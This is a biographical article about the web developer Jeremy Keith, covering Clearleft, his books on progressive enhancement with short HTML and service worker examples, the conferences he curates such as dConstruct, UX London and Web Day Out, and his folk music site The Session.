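# Jeremy Keith: web developer, author and co-founder of Clearleft

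## His career and the founding of Clearleft

Jeremy Keith is an Irish web developer who lives in Brighton, on the south coast of England. He works at Clearleft, a design agency he founded there in 2005 with Andy Budd and Richard Rutter. Other web developers are more likely to know him for his writing and conferences than for the agency's client work. He has written five books on building websites (*DOM Scripting*, *Bulletproof Ajax*, *HTML5 for Web Designers*, *Resilient Web Design* and *Going Offline*), curated conferences such as dConstruct and UX London, and kept a blog at adactio.com for more than twenty years.

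Keith is a front-end developer, which means he writes the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser. The rest runs on a server, a computer elsewhere that sends out pages on request. Developers can choose the server but not the browser, which may be on a new phone or a ten-year-old laptop. Much of what Keith has argued starts from that fact.

### The languages of the browser, and the quarrel over standards

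Browsers work with three languages. HTML gives a page its structure by marking which parts are headings, links or forms. CSS sets the appearance, from the typeface to the width of the columns. JavaScript adds behaviour, such as a menu that opens at a click or a form that flags a missing postcode before the visitor sends it. When a browser loads a page, it turns the HTML into a tree of objects in memory called the Document Object Model, or DOM, with an object for each heading, paragraph and link. A script changes the page by finding an object and altering it, and the browser then redraws the screen.

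In *Smashing Conference closing keynote*, Keith (November 2013) explained that browsers skip an unfamiliar HTML tag or CSS rule and carry on with the rest. A browser too old to support search boxes, for example, shows a plain text box, which still works. An unfamiliar JavaScript command throws an error instead. Partly for this reason, Keith puts HTML first. He told net magazine, in Creative Bloq's *Jeremy Keith on the importance of creating products that last*, that CSS might one day go away but that he expected HTML to be around for a good while.

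All of this depends on browsers interpreting the languages the same way, which they did not do in the late 1990s. Netscape and Microsoft competed by adding their own features, and their browsers gave scripts different ways to reach the objects on a page. To make a picture slide across the screen, a developer wrote the script twice, once for Netscape Navigator and once for Internet Explorer, with a test at the top to pick the right version. Keith did this on the first version of adactio.com, and in the 2013 keynote he called the result awful. Many developers skipped this work and put a button on their sites telling visitors which browser to use.

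The proposed solution was web standards, published specifications that let one page work in every browser. The term also refers to the movement that pressed browser makers and developers to follow them. The objections were practical. Designers of the period arranged their pages with invisible tables, a part of HTML meant for rows and columns of data, and adjusted positions with transparent images one pixel wide. This was a hack, but it looked much the same everywhere. CSS was the proper tool, but browsers supported it patchily, so a designer who switched took on extra work and some risk for benefits the client might never notice. Then Internet Explorer won most of the market, and Microsoft left version 6, from 2001, without a successor for five years, which gave developers another reason to build only for that browser.

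Supporters of standards, including Keith, answered that standards-based pages were lighter, worked better with screen readers (programs that read pages aloud), and would keep working in future browsers. Keith belonged to the Web Standards Project, the movement's main campaign group, according to his author page, *The Author*. He told net magazine that developers shouldn't ask clients for permission to stop using tables, because clients care whether the site meets their needs, and the engineering is the developer's job.

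Asked about the state of the web in *5 Questions for Jeremy Keith* (Keith and j9t, 2025), Keith said the remaining differences between browsers were generally small.

### From a bakery in Freiburg to freelance work in Brighton

Keith came to the web late, through music. As a boy he enjoyed programming in BASIC on his ZX81, a home computer with one kilobyte of memory, but he then turned to art and bands. He dropped out of art college in Ireland and, in the early to mid 1990s, went to Freiburg, a university town in south-west Germany, where he played the bouzouki on the street during the town's official busking hours. Later he sold bread in a bakery.

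Keith's band was proud of its email address but had no website, and he offered to make one. In an interview published in *Exclusive Videos And Interviews (Part 1)* (Friedman, 2012), he says he assumed that web design needed expensive software, so he asked an old friend from art college which program to buy. The friend told him to open a text editor, type some HTML, save the file and open it in a browser. Keith could hardly believe that it worked. He learned the rest from people who had shared their knowledge online for free, and he still thanks them for it in *Idea of the Week* (Keith).

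The site went up in 1998. Other sites had a button at the bottom of the page recommending a browser, but Keith put a line there saying the site looked best in any browser at any width. Fifteen years later he showed it to a conference audience in Freiburg and called it insufferably smug. Because he was showing the original files rather than relying on memory, the line is also decent evidence that he held his best-known opinion before he had any clients.

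A second band, the Salonorchester Alhambra, then paid him to build its site. He used tables for the layout, as was usual then, though the page stretched to fit the window. Around the same time he started The Session, a site for Irish traditional music, and had to learn server programming and databases to run it. More paid work came in and he left the bakery.

Keith moved to Brighton soon after, in 2000, judging by his remark in September 2012 that he had not been back to Freiburg for twelve years. He chose the town because the band's singer had gone there to finish a degree and a flat came free in the singer's building, not because of its web scene. There he found people who were blogging and doing the same sort of work. He freelanced as a front-end developer until 2005, according to *Jeremy Keith*, his page on Clearleft's site.

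### Three founders and a logo

Clearleft appeared in stages over about six months. In March 2005 Budd and Keith gave talks at South by Southwest, the festival in Austin, Texas. Budd (2005), in *Introducing Clearleft*, written that September, describes a logo on their slides with no company name beside it. Clearleft recalled on its fifteenth anniversary that the founders announced their plans at the festival, though "announced" may be a bit strong. They incorporated the company in May. At @media, a web conference held that year, they introduced themselves as Clearleft's directors, put a link to a holding page on their slides and handed out business cards with the ink still wet.

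Clearleft effectively began in September 2005, when the three founders started working together for their first clients. On 21 September Budd announced the public website, which client work and book deadlines had delayed. He wanted a permanent "beta" label on the logo, as many websites had in 2005, but the other two vetoed it. According to the anniversary account, all three founders quit full-time jobs that month, though for Keith this must mean giving up freelancing.

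The name Clearleft is a joke for people who write CSS, where the declaration "clear: left" places an element below anything floated to the left. Keith has said he also likes that the name sounds left-wing.

All three were directors, and later accounts show how they divided the work. Budd was managing director for most of the company's first fifteen years and the driving force behind its conferences and software products. Rutter took over as managing director about two years before Budd left. Keith led the technical side, and in the company's first months he was teaching workshops on Ajax, then a new technique for updating part of a web page with data from a server without reloading the whole page.

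Clearleft's first client was a company in Slovenia that wanted a social photography platform. It then worked on separate projects for Lancaster University Management School and London South Bank University. Many of its early clients were start-ups, most of which are now little known, but universities kept hiring Clearleft. By 2020 it had worked for at least nine universities, as well as the BBC, Spotify, Penguin Books and the Natural History Museum.

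### From making websites to working with design teams

Clearleft's first business cards carried the line "we make websites better". Over fifteen years the company grew from three people to nearly thirty, and its services changed. By 2020 it was describing its work as improving things from the inside, by working closely with its clients' own designers.

In a 2013 keynote, Keith described a tool called a pattern primer, a single page that displays every component of a site, such as a button or a search form, next to the HTML that produces it. He said Clearleft made these for clients all the time and that they were useful to hand over. The client's own staff can then assemble new pages from the parts. Collections like this grew into what the industry now calls design systems. Maintaining a design system is a job for an in-house team, so an agency that is good at them will eventually end up advising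 in-house teams.

In 2025, its twentieth year, Clearleft settled on describing itself as "strategic design partners", meaning that it shapes how clients' in-house teams do design and helps organisations use design to their advantage. The year's projects partly support that description. Clearleft (2025) described a design system for University of the Arts London that its staff built with the university's own, regularly spending days working together. The same review also lists a new website for ERMI, a small financial technology company, so the agency still makes websites. In *Five years of employee ownership*, Clearleft conceded that some people see it as a web development agency, and said this no longer reflects what it does.

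### The sale to the staff

In 2020 the founders sold most of Clearleft to its employees through an employee ownership trust, which Moss (2025), in *How to*, defines as a trust that holds a company's shares on behalf of everyone who works there. Staff own the company indirectly and do not each get shares to keep or sell. Britain introduced the model in 2014 with tax incentives, and Pendleton, Robinson and Nuttall (2023), in *Employee ownership in the UK*, found a steep rise in employee-owned firms from that year, which they attributed to the incentives and better regulation.

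Clearleft's trust became the majority shareholder. Little changed day to day. Clearleft told its clients that the leadership team and board structure were staying the same, but that the board now had to act in the trust's interest. Profits that might have gone to a few owners would benefit the staff. Five years later, the employees were voting in new trustees.

The founders explained in the same announcement that they had always made decisions with the team in mind and were now making it official. They also wanted to send a signal during the pandemic, when some agency owners were looking after themselves first. They recalled an owner in the previous downturn who had boasted about a new company Audi the same week he laid off a third of his staff.

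This is the company's own account, written to please staff and clients, and there were other reasons to sell. In 2020, an owner could sell a controlling stake to such a trust without paying capital gains tax. Budd also wanted to leave, and Budd (2021), in *Clear(Left)*, presents employee ownership as one step in a succession plan he had been working on for two and a half years. The stated motives could still be true, since a founder who wants to leave and would hate to see a consultancy absorb the company has good reason to choose a trust.

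Budd's last day was 29 January 2021. He had already handed over most of his stake, and he stayed on as a minority shareholder, non-executive director and trustee. Rutter and Keith remained on the board. In a statement from Clearleft, Keith said Budd's departure felt like the end of the first chapter of the company's story.

### What Keith does there

Keith's job titles are a poor guide to his work because he makes them up. He dislikes titles on principle, and for years he changed his own on the company website every couple of weeks. When net magazine visited, he was "sparkly code princess". Conference organisers tended to want a more serious title, and Webstock's *Jeremy Keith*, a speaker biography from the later 2010s, lists him as technical lead.

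By then he had been moving away from client projects for some time. He told net magazine that he used to make websites and now managed people who made them much better and faster than he did. Eventually he stopped writing front-end code for clients. He explains in his post *Magic*, from the winter of 2025–26, that he is slow, so it makes more sense to give the work to a quicker developer. He also refuses to use React, a JavaScript framework (ready-made code that a developer's own code has to fit into), and clients kept arriving having already chosen it. He adds that anyone who wants a career in front-end development should probably not copy him. He still builds the occasional site by hand for a Clearleft event.

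Clearleft's staff page calls him the agency's research and development wing, meaning that he tries out new technologies and keeps track of where the web is going. It also lists him as curator of UX London, host of the Leading Design conferences and presenter of the company podcast. But in 2025 he told an interviewer that he was now mostly working on events. He works part-time, having dropped to four days a week in 2021 and later to three, Tuesday to Thursday, for less pay. In February 2026 he wrote that he was thinking about winding down further over the next few years.

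Keith was still at Clearleft in the autumn of 2026. His home page listed him as working there in June, and the agency's list of articles, *Our thoughts and perspectives*, includes two by him from that year: a March report on Web Day Out, a conference about what browsers can do without frameworks, and a 21 October piece about the foundations of design systems.

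## His books and the method they teach

Four of Keith's five books teach technologies that were new or newly fashionable at the time. *Resilient Web Design* explains the reasoning behind the other four. All five apply progressive enhancement, which means building a page that works with the simplest technology and then adding features for browsers that support them. Keith didn't invent the method. Steven Champeon and Nick Finck presented it under that name at South by Southwest in 2003, as Keith recounts in chapter 5 of *Resilient Web Design*. He has worked mostly on applying it to JavaScript, where it is hardest to follow.

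### *DOM Scripting* and a form that needs no script

*DOM Scripting* came out in 2005 from friends of ED, a publisher of books for web designers. Keith wrote it for designers rather than programmers and expected readers to know some CSS. In *Hijax*, a post on the book's blog, Keith (2006) described it as an introduction to JavaScript and the DOM with an emphasis on best practices. Among these, he argued hardest for unobtrusive JavaScript, a term the developer Stuart Langridge had coined in 2002.

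At the time, developers often wrote their scripts directly into the HTML. A link that opened a menu might have a bare "#" where its address should be, so without the script it led nowhere. Crawlers, the programs that download pages for search engines, mostly didn't run JavaScript and couldn't follow it either. With unobtrusive JavaScript, the link has a real address and the script sits in a separate file. When that file loads, the script finds the link through the DOM and adds the behaviour, but the link still works if the file never loads.

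Take a comment form under an article. In HTML it needs very little:

```html
<form id="comment-form" action="/comments" method="post">
  <label for="comment">Your comment</label>
  <textarea id="comment" name="comment" required></textarea>
  <button>Send</button>
</form>
```

When the visitor presses the button, the browser sends the text to the address in `action`. The server stores it and returns the whole page with the new comment added. CSS puts the label above the box, sets the box's width and colours the button. Anyone can now use the form, which contains no JavaScript.

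A second edition of the book, with Jeffrey Sambells as co-author, followed in 2010. The Internet Archive holds a scan of the first.

### *Bulletproof Ajax* and Hijax

Keith had planned to leave Ajax out of *DOM Scripting* as too advanced, but it became popular while he was writing, so he covered it in the last chapter. He had noticed that developers who accepted progressive enhancement for CSS dropped it as soon as Ajax was involved. They told him that they were now building applications and the old rules didn't apply.

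New Riders published Keith's second book, *Bulletproof Ajax*, in February 2007. He wrote it for front-end developers who already used web standards but found Ajax intimidating, and in the introduction he tells Java programmers to put it back on the shelf. He told his readers that the code was fairly simple. The hard part, he said, was that too many Ajax applications resembled a house of cards, locking out users whose browsers lacked a single technology. The book is still available through O'Reilly's subscription service.

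Keith's technique is called Hijax, because the script hijacks what the browser was about to do. The developer first builds an old-fashioned site in which links and forms send information to the server and get whole pages back, then adds JavaScript that intercepts those links and forms. One reader of the 2006 post called the name a "dumb buzz word" but thought the concept was good.

The script finds the comment form through the DOM and waits for the visitor to press Send. It then sends the text to the server itself and cancels the browser's own submission. The server returns just the new comment, and the script inserts it into the list without reloading the rest of the page. This takes some planning, because the server has to be able to produce the comment alone as well as the full page. In his slides *Progressive Enhancement with Hijax*, Keith compares the parts of such a page to Lego bricks.

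In the same slides, the function that sends the data returns "true" if the browser can make an Ajax request and "false" if it can't. The form's script returns the opposite value to the browser, so it cancels the ordinary submission only when it can send the comment by Ajax.

If a company firewall blocks the script, the browser sends the form in the ordinary way and the visitor gets a full page load, which is slower. If the stylesheet fails to load too, the form appears in the browser's default typeface with a plain grey button. It is ugly, but people can still comment. Keith would say it works, because he cares whether the visitor can finish the task. In The Web Ahead's *Understanding the Web with Jeremy Keith* (2015), he told the host, Jen Simmons, that when people complain that a site doesn't work on some device, they often mean it looks different there.

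With Hijax, if the script cancels the ordinary form submission and its own request then fails, the visitor presses Send and nothing happens. The developer has to write extra code to catch the error and, for instance, submit the form the ordinary way. If the HTML itself never arrives, the visitor gets nothing, a problem Keith did not address until *Going Offline*.

### *HTML5 for Web Designers* and tags no browser knows

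Keith's *HTML5 for Web Designers* (2010) was the first title from A Book Apart, which Jeffrey Zeldman, Mandy Brown and Jason Santa Maria founded to publish short books for people who make websites. Zeldman wrote in the foreword that there was only one author for the job. The HTML5 specification was longer than any earlier HTML specification, partly because it also defined how browsers should handle badly written pages. Designers needed to know which parts concerned them and which they could use straight away.

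Designers could already use quite a lot of HTML5 because of how browsers treat elements they don't recognise. In the chapter *Using HTML5 Today*, Keith explains that most browsers will let a designer use and style any element, even an invented one. The browser shows the text inside the tag and applies the designer's CSS. It has no default style for the element, so a new `section` appears on the same line as its neighbours until a CSS rule puts it on its own line. Browsers tolerate typing errors in the same way. *Why is JavaScript fragile* gives the example of typing `dvi` for `div`, which slightly affects the page's layout but leaves all its text visible.

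Unlike other browsers, Internet Explorer did not style the new HTML elements until a script had created one of each in memory, so for a few years designers needed JavaScript just to style them.

Old browsers show any new kind of form field as a plain text box, as they do with search boxes. With `type="email"`, the visitor loses only the special keyboard that some phones show for email addresses. The fallback is weaker for `type="date"` because the visitor has no calendar to click on and has to guess how to write the date. The designer therefore still needs a label that gives the format or a script that draws a calendar. In another chapter, *Web Forms 2.0*, Keith shows how a script can first check whether the browser supports date fields. The script creates a field in memory, sets its type to "date" and reads the type back. If the browser doesn't support date fields, the result is "text".

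HTML can grow without breaking old pages because new elements do little harm in old browsers, and new browsers keep displaying old elements. The HTML5 specification, for example, tells designers to stop using the `font` tag but still tells browsers how to display it.

The W3C, the web's main standards body, had tried a stricter approach with XHTML 2, which would have dropped the existing image tag and required browsers to stop at the first error and show nothing. In *The Design Of HTML5*, Keith compares XHTML 2 to the decimal clock of the French Revolution, which was logical but nobody used.

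Some of *HTML5 for Web Designers* is out of date. For example, it explains a scheme for browsers to work out heading levels from how sections nest, which browsers never adopted. *HTML5 for Web Designers, Second Edition* (Keith and Andrew, 2016) updates the text, with the CSS specialist Rachel Andrew as the new co-author. The second edition is on O'Reilly's service, and the first is free to read on the book's own site.

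### *Resilient Web Design* and the three steps

Keith self-published *Resilient Web Design* in 2016 as a free website. The browser stores the whole book, so readers who have opened it once can continue offline. It contains hardly any code and much more history than his other books, and suits anyone who makes websites, including designers who never write a script. By 2016 developers were building entire sites that showed nothing until their JavaScript had run, and the book argues against this.

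The argument starts before the web, with Jon Postel, an engineer on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. Postel's rule was to be strict about what you send and tolerant about what you accept. A machine that received a damaged but readable packet should process it anyway. In chapter 4 of *Resilient Web Design*, Keith points out that browsers apply the same tolerance to HTML and CSS. They can do this because both languages describe a result, such as "this is a heading", and leave the method to the browser. JavaScript gives instructions, and a program can't safely skip one.

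Keith then points out an inconsistency among web designers. They rejected XHTML 2 because one mistake would have blanked the page, but a few years later they built whole sites in JavaScript, which handles errors about as strictly. His example is NASA's 2015 website, where visitors who wanted the latest news saw a black screen until their browsers had downloaded and run three megabytes of JavaScript.

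The comparison isn't quite fair, because a developer who mistypes a line of JavaScript will usually find the error while testing. Keith is more convincing on failures that testing misses, and borrows a list of them from Langridge. The download may stall, a mobile operator may tamper with the file, or a browser extension may change the page in a way that breaks the script. He adds that every visitor is without JavaScript until it finishes loading.

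Keith sets out his three-step method in chapter 6 of *Resilient Web Design*: find the core function, deliver it with the simplest technology that can do it, and then enhance. On a social network, for example, the core function is sending and receiving messages, which an HTML list and form can do. CSS improves the look, Ajax removes the page reloads, and WebSockets, which keep a connection open between browser and server, can deliver new messages the moment someone sends them. A visitor whose browser supports none of these enhancements can still send a message.

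The steps also work on a single part of a page. A map on a restaurant's site is there to tell people where the restaurant is, and the address in text does that. The developer can then add a picture of a map, replace the picture with a map that visitors can drag, and show the distance to the restaurant if the browser can find the visitor's location.

Before making each of these additions, the script checks that the browser supports the features it needs. Developers at BBC News called this "cutting the mustard". Keith notes that browsers that fail the check need no further instructions, because they already have a working page.

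### *Going Offline* and a page request without a connection

All of this depends on the HTML arriving. The web developer Aaron Gustafson wrote in the foreword to *Going Offline* that the network was the web's Achilles' heel. Before service workers, a visitor who lost the connection usually got the browser's error page.

A Book Apart published *Going Offline* in April 2018. Keith wrote it for web designers. He explained in *Technical balance* that he had two technical editors with opposite levels of experience, so that the text would be both correct and clear to a beginner. According to the book's imprint, they were Amber Wilson and Jake Archibald, and Archibald had helped write the service worker specification.

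A service worker is a script that a website installs in the visitor's browser. From then on it can answer the site's requests from stored copies when there is no connection. For ordinary pages, Keith recommends in *Refining Your Service Worker* that the script try the network first, because visitors want the latest version. This shortened script follows the same order as the one in the book:

```js
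addEventListener('fetch', event => {
  const { request } = event;
  // Leave images, scripts and submitted forms to the browser
  if (request.mode !== 'navigate' || request.method !== 'GET') return;
  event.respondWith(getPage(event));
});

async function getPage(event) {
  try {
    // 1. Try the network
    const page = await fetch(event.request);
    // 2. Store a copy for next time
    const copy = page.clone();
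    event.waitUntil(
      caches.open('pages').then(store => store.put(event.request, copy))
    );
    return page;
  } catch {
    // 3. No connection: look for a stored copy
    const stored = await caches.match(event.request);
    // 4. Nothing stored: show the offline page
    return stored || caches.match('/offline.html');
  }
}
```

When the visitor opens an article at home, the request succeeds, the browser displays the page, and the script stores a copy. The script has to clone the page first because the data arrives as a stream, which a program can read only once. The browser might shut down the service worker once the page has arrived, so `waitUntil` keeps it running until the copy is saved.

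The next day, the visitor opens the same article on a train in a tunnel. The request fails, so the script finds yesterday's copy and the browser shows it. If the visitor then follows a link to an article they have never read, there is no copy, so they get the offline page, which the script must have stored when it was first installed. In *Service Worker Strategies*, Keith suggests giving the offline page some personality, and mentions that the hotel site Trivago offers a maze to play.

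The visitor still needs a connection for the first visit, and a comment sent from the tunnel fails because this script doesn't handle forms. Trying the network first also works badly on a weak signal, because the visitor waits for the request to fail before seeing the stored copy. For articles that rarely change, Keith recommends showing the stored copy at once and fetching a fresh one in the background. The page then appears almost instantly but may be one version out of date.

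A Book Apart has since stopped selling books. In December 2024, Keith announced in *Going Offline is online …for free* (2024) that he had put the book's full text on the web, with PDF and ePub versions. He reread the book while converting it, almost seven years after writing it, and said in Clearleft's *Going Offline free to read* that it stood up well.

### Extra work and application-like sites

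In chapter 7 of *Resilient Web Design*, Keith responds to developers' complaint that progressive enhancement makes them build everything twice. He accepts that a developer may end up writing the same form-processing code for the browser and the server, though running JavaScript in both places can reduce the duplication. He mainly argues that only the core function needs a basic version, and that the work gets quicker with practice, as CSS layouts did for him. He calls the early effort "technical credit", the opposite of technical debt, which is what programmers call hasty decisions that cause trouble later.

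The complaint is weak for a comment form. The server has to check each comment anyway, because anyone can send it data without using the form. The complaint is stronger for a screen full of linked charts and filters, where a plain HTML version could be a separate project.

Keith also writes that, given a choice between making something his problem or the user's, he will make it his every time. That is admirable, but a start-up with two developers and six months of funding might reasonably choose otherwise.

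Some people object that the method is too simple for large sites. Keith replies that people said the same about CSS layouts until Wired and ESPN adopted them, and about responsive design, in which a page adapts to the width of the screen, until the Boston Globe did. These examples show little more than that sceptics have been wrong before, and Keith wrote in 2016 that the method still needed a poster child. He also admits that it is hard to sell, since people with new phones and good connections never notice it, and he advises using it without asking the boss. He gives no figures for how often scripts fail.

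The other objection is that some sites are applications. Keith replied in 2006 that most applications, including Word and email, still work on documents, and that Ajax only spares the user from reloading them. He cited a test by the developer Chad Dickerson, who opened two Ajax applications in Lynx, a text-only browser. Backpack, an online organiser, worked, but Gmail failed. Gmail still became one of the world's most popular email services, so failing in Lynx evidently did it little harm.

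Ten years later he considered a harder case, a word processor in the browser. Its users need to write, edit and share documents. A large text box and a Save button are enough for writing and editing, and a web address is enough for sharing. Developers can then add Ajax to save the work continuously and WebSockets to let several people edit at once.

This works if editing together is an extra. If it is the reason people chose the product, the basic version lacks the core function, and two colleagues who press Save a minute apart may overwrite each other's work. The result depends on the first step, identifying the core function, and the three steps offer no way to resolve disagreements about it. Keith concedes that a 3D game would need complex technology from the start, but thinks such cases are rarer than developers believe. He is surely right about shops, news sites and government forms.

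### The rule about JavaScript

Keith also has a rule for scripting: "JavaScript should do what only JavaScript can do." The list of such things keeps getting shorter. In the 1990s developers used scripts to change an image when the pointer passed over it and to check that visitors had filled in a form. CSS now does the first job and HTML the second, and browsers have built-in sliders and calendars, which also used to need scripts. On the comment form, the `required` attribute blocks empty comments, so JavaScript is needed only to add the new comment without reloading the page.

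Keith calls the rule Keith's Law and was pleased to hear it quoted twice on stage at CSS Day, a conference in Amsterdam, in June 2026 (Keith, 2026).

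## The conferences and community websites he has run

CSS Day, where Keith heard his law quoted, is the one conference he attends every year no matter what. At most others, he is working. He used to give a lot of talks, but early in 2026 he told the beyond tellerrand podcast that he now tends to host events instead. He also curates some of the events he hosts, which takes much longer than hosting.

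### How he puts a line-up together

A conference's curator decides what it is about, who speaks and in which order. Keith gets annoyed when organisers make him choose between talks because, he told the podcast, they are making him curate the event himself. At one conference with separate design and development tracks, he stood outside the two doors wanting to hear both speakers.

His fullest account of the work is *Curating UX London 2025* (Keith, 2025), which describes six months spent on Clearleft's conference about user experience, the design of products around the people who use them. He spent most of that time gathering candidates, some of whom he approached and some of whom sent in proposals, and then had to cut the list down. He thought he would miss many people if he relied on his own contacts, but that relying on proposals alone would limit his search to the people who were easiest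 to find. He received more than 100 proposals, replied to every one, and told people why he had turned them down if they asked.

He likes to put newcomers next to well-known names. At UX London 2024, the talks that most surprised him came from Clarissa Gardner and Benaz Irani, neither of whom he had met before. Three weeks before the event, he lost a speaker, Kara Kane, because the government had called a snap election and its digital staff had to be careful about what they said in public. He announced a replacement, Peter Boersma, in *Another speaker for UX London*.

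### dConstruct

Budd curated the first dConstruct, Clearleft's first conference, about three months after the agency started work. The founders organised it in six weeks. According to Clearleft's 2020 timeline, it was the second web design conference in Britain, after @media, and tickets sold out in half an hour. About 100 people attended, and Keith remembers asking all their friends who could give a talk. Many of the talks were about front-end code. By 2007 dConstruct had moved to the Brighton Dome, a concert hall, and sold 600 tickets in a day.

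Other British conferences then began covering the same subjects. Clearleft moved dConstruct to topics nobody else was talking about but didn't tell its audience, so one year people arrived expecting technical talks and got abstract ones. The podcast's host, who first went around that time, recalls people telling him he should have come when it was a web conference.

At the dConstruct conference in 2010, Keith gave the opening remarks and taught a workshop on HTML5, according to dConstruct's *Exhibition Preview* (2010). He later put together the 2012, 2013 and 2014 editions, as he wrote on Clearleft's *Thinking* page.

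The theme of dConstruct in 2012 was "playing with the future". Clearleft chose nine speakers from a list of more than a hundred, including the writer Ben Hammersley, the novelist Lauren Beukes and Seb Lee-Delisle, an artist who works with lasers. The 2013 theme was "communicating with machines", and Keith mixed web specialists such as Luke Wroblewski with the comedian Adam Buxton and Sarah Angliss, a musician who builds robots. In 2014 the theme was "living with the network". The speakers included the novelists Warren Ellis and Cory Doctorow, and some talks covered surveillance and connected devices. In *dConstruct 2013*, Edgar remembers Keith, as host, telling the crowd after lunch to "self-organise like nanobots into the middle" to make room for latecomers.

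Budd told Grannell (2012), in *Andy Budd on dConstruct 2012*, that the conference was "brain candy for a curious mind" and that nobody would leave having learnt a new skill unless they had also booked one of the workshops on the days before. Keith had trouble describing dConstruct, and wrote on the sites for both 2013 and 2014 that you kind of had to be there.

In 2015 Keith stepped back from curating dConstruct, and Budd took over the line-up. Keith wrote that he was proud of his three editions but didn't have the fortitude to do it indefinitely. He interviewed that year's speakers for a podcast. It was the last annual dConstruct. When the beyond tellerrand host asked whether conferences in general had hit a dip, Keith said the subject matter was probably the problem, because people couldn't persuade their bosses to send them. This is plausible, since UX London, which is much easier to justify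 to an employer, has kept going.

Clearleft planned to revive dConstruct in September 2020, its fifteenth anniversary, but the pandemic pushed the company's events online. dConstruct returned in 2022 for one day at the Duke of York's, an old Brighton cinema, with standard tickets at £298. Keith curated it around "design transformation", and six of the eight speakers listed by dConstruct (2022) had spoken there before. In *The last dConstruct*, Hidde describes Lee-Delisle using lasers to project a moon-landing game on the wall while the audience applauded to control the lander's thrust. Keith says he misses the event.

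### One day, one subject

Keith usually starts a smaller event because he senses "something in the air", as he put it on the podcast. Around 2012, it was responsive design. Clearleft was already using it for clients, and Keith knew that developers elsewhere were struggling with it and assumed everyone else had worked it out. He wanted to bring them together so they could learn that nobody had worked it out yet.

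Keith held the first Responsive Day Out in Brighton in 2013. (He remembers it as about 2011, but Clearleft's timeline is more likely to be right.) Tickets sold out in under 48 hours. Three speakers gave 20-minute talks one after another, then joined Keith on a sofa to answer his questions, a format he says he stole from an arts event called Improving Reality. He deliberately kept the event rough, with no lunch provided and Clearleft stickers instead of badges. A second edition followed in 2014 and a third and last in 2015. Keith wrote for Clearleft that tickets for the last one cost "a measly £80".

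Patterns Day, which began in 2017 at the Duke of York's, did the same for design systems. Clearleft calls it the first European conference on the subject. An American one, Clarity, already existed, so Keith wrote to ask its organiser for her blessing. She told him to go ahead and to invite her over. He dropped the sofa interviews and lengthened the talks to 30 minutes. He was still hosting Patterns Day in March 2024.

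Keith's colleagues have run some of Clearleft's one-day conferences. Rutter ran Ampersand, on web typography, and another colleague curated Research By The Sea in February 2025. Keith also organised the first Science Hack Day, in London in 2010, where participants spent a weekend building things with scientific data.

### UX London and the ticket problem

One edition of dConstruct focused heavily on user experience and was so well received that Clearleft considered changing the whole conference. Instead, it started a second one, UX London, in 2009, with speakers including Don Norman and Jared Spool. A few years later, designers at UX London kept telling the organisers that they had been promoted and didn't know how to manage people, so Clearleft launched Leading Design for them in 2016.

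Keith's 2024 edition of UX London ran from 18 to 20 June, with a day each on research, product design, and running design teams and systems. Speakers give talks in the morning and lead workshops in the afternoon. He tells workshop leaders to spend more time on exercises, preferably away from a computer, than on talking. Venues are hard to find because few places in London suit both talks and workshops and still have some atmosphere.

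The event is also expensive to put on. Keith divides Clearleft's conferences into big ones, with high rewards and high risks, and one-day events in Brighton, which will never make much money but can't bankrupt the company either. If nobody came to one of the small ones, Clearleft would lose some money, but a disaster at UX London would be far worse.

In 2024 it looked as if he might get one. Ticket sales were slow for most of the year, then in the last few weeks Clearleft sold more tickets than in the previous six months. *Last Minute*, Keith's post from that September, compares the wait to playing poker. Organisers have to commit to paying for a venue well before the event, so people who buy late can cause the cancellation of a conference they intended to go to. Front Conference cancelled its 2024 event because it sold too few tickets in advance.

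Keith doesn't know why people have started buying tickets late. He dates the change to the pandemic and doubts that it is specific to technology, because a friend at a theatre in Cork had noticed it too. The CSS Day organiser reports in QuirksMode's *Conference organising in 2026* (2026) that fewer people are buying tickets and that they are buying them later. He adds that sponsors rescued a conference he ran in 2025, which didn't come close to selling out. Keith reassured a worried fellow organiser in 2024 that the sales would come in the end, but that may not be true every year.

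Sponsors have also become harder to find. A conference on one topic appeals strongly to only a few companies, while a broad one like dConstruct isn't an obvious fit for any. Keith also admits he doesn't know how to reach younger developers. He can advertise UX London on LinkedIn, but for front-end events he relies on his blog, whose readers he calls "developers of a certain age".

### Web Day Out

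Keith's next conference, Web Day Out, addressed that problem. It took place on 12 March 2026 in the Brighton Dome's Studio Theatre, with eight 30-minute talks about what browsers can already do. In Clearleft's *Announcing Web Day Out*, he ruled out talks on libraries, frameworks and build tools and guaranteed "absolutely no so-called 'AI'". He wanted the talks to cover features that browsers already supported well, so that people could use them at work the following Monday. He felt that many developers had learned React to get a job and had never looked at what browsers had gained since.

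He arranged the talks in pairs. Jemima Abu showed how HTML and CSS can replace common JavaScript components, and Rachel Andrew explained how to decide which browsers to support. Aleth Gueguen described a web app for use at sea, where there is often no connection, and Harry Roberts attacked single-page apps, which load once and then use JavaScript to draw every screen. Manuel Matuzovič and Rutter both spoke about CSS. Jake Archibald described the long effort to let designers style drop-down menus in browsers, and Lola Odelola explained what adding a feature to a browser involves.

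Keith called the event "cheap and cheerful". Tickets cost £225, or £270 with VAT, the price listed in Fronteers' *Web Day Out 2026*. They cost much more than tickets to the last Responsive Day Out, even after adjusting for a decade of inflation.

Keith had worried that the audience at Web Day Out would already agree with him. In *That was Web Day Out*, Keith (2026) says he was pleased to see younger faces among the veterans, and that one young developer told him she would no longer build everything as a single-page app. Her change of mind is only weak evidence that the event persuaded people, and some of the attendees who wrote about the day clearly agreed with him before they arrived, including one who had nearly finished moving a site off React. But they liked the event, and Fronteers' *Web Day Out 2027* lists a second edition for next March, though the date is still tentative.

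### The Session

Keith says that of everything he has made, he is proudest of The Session, his website for Irish traditional music. A session is an informal gathering, usually in a pub, where musicians play tunes they all know. The site began as a few pages on adactio.com, where he posted the sheet music for one tune a week with a short commentary. After he started to run out of tunes, he launched it on 3 June 2001 at its own address, thesession.org, where anyone could sign up and add more.

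Members add a tune by typing it in ABC notation, which uses letters for notes and numbers for their length, so `A2` is an A held twice as long as `A`. Visitors can read the tune as sheet music. Traditional musicians rarely agree on exactly how a tune goes, so members can add their own versions, called settings, to the same page. FolkWorks' *The Session* advises players to compare the versions and, if none suits them, to write out another.

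The collection now contains tens of thousands of settings. Members can save tunes in personal tune books, look up recordings, or find a session in a town they are visiting. Keith makes the site's data available to download, and other people have used it to map the world's sessions and the Irish place names in tune titles.

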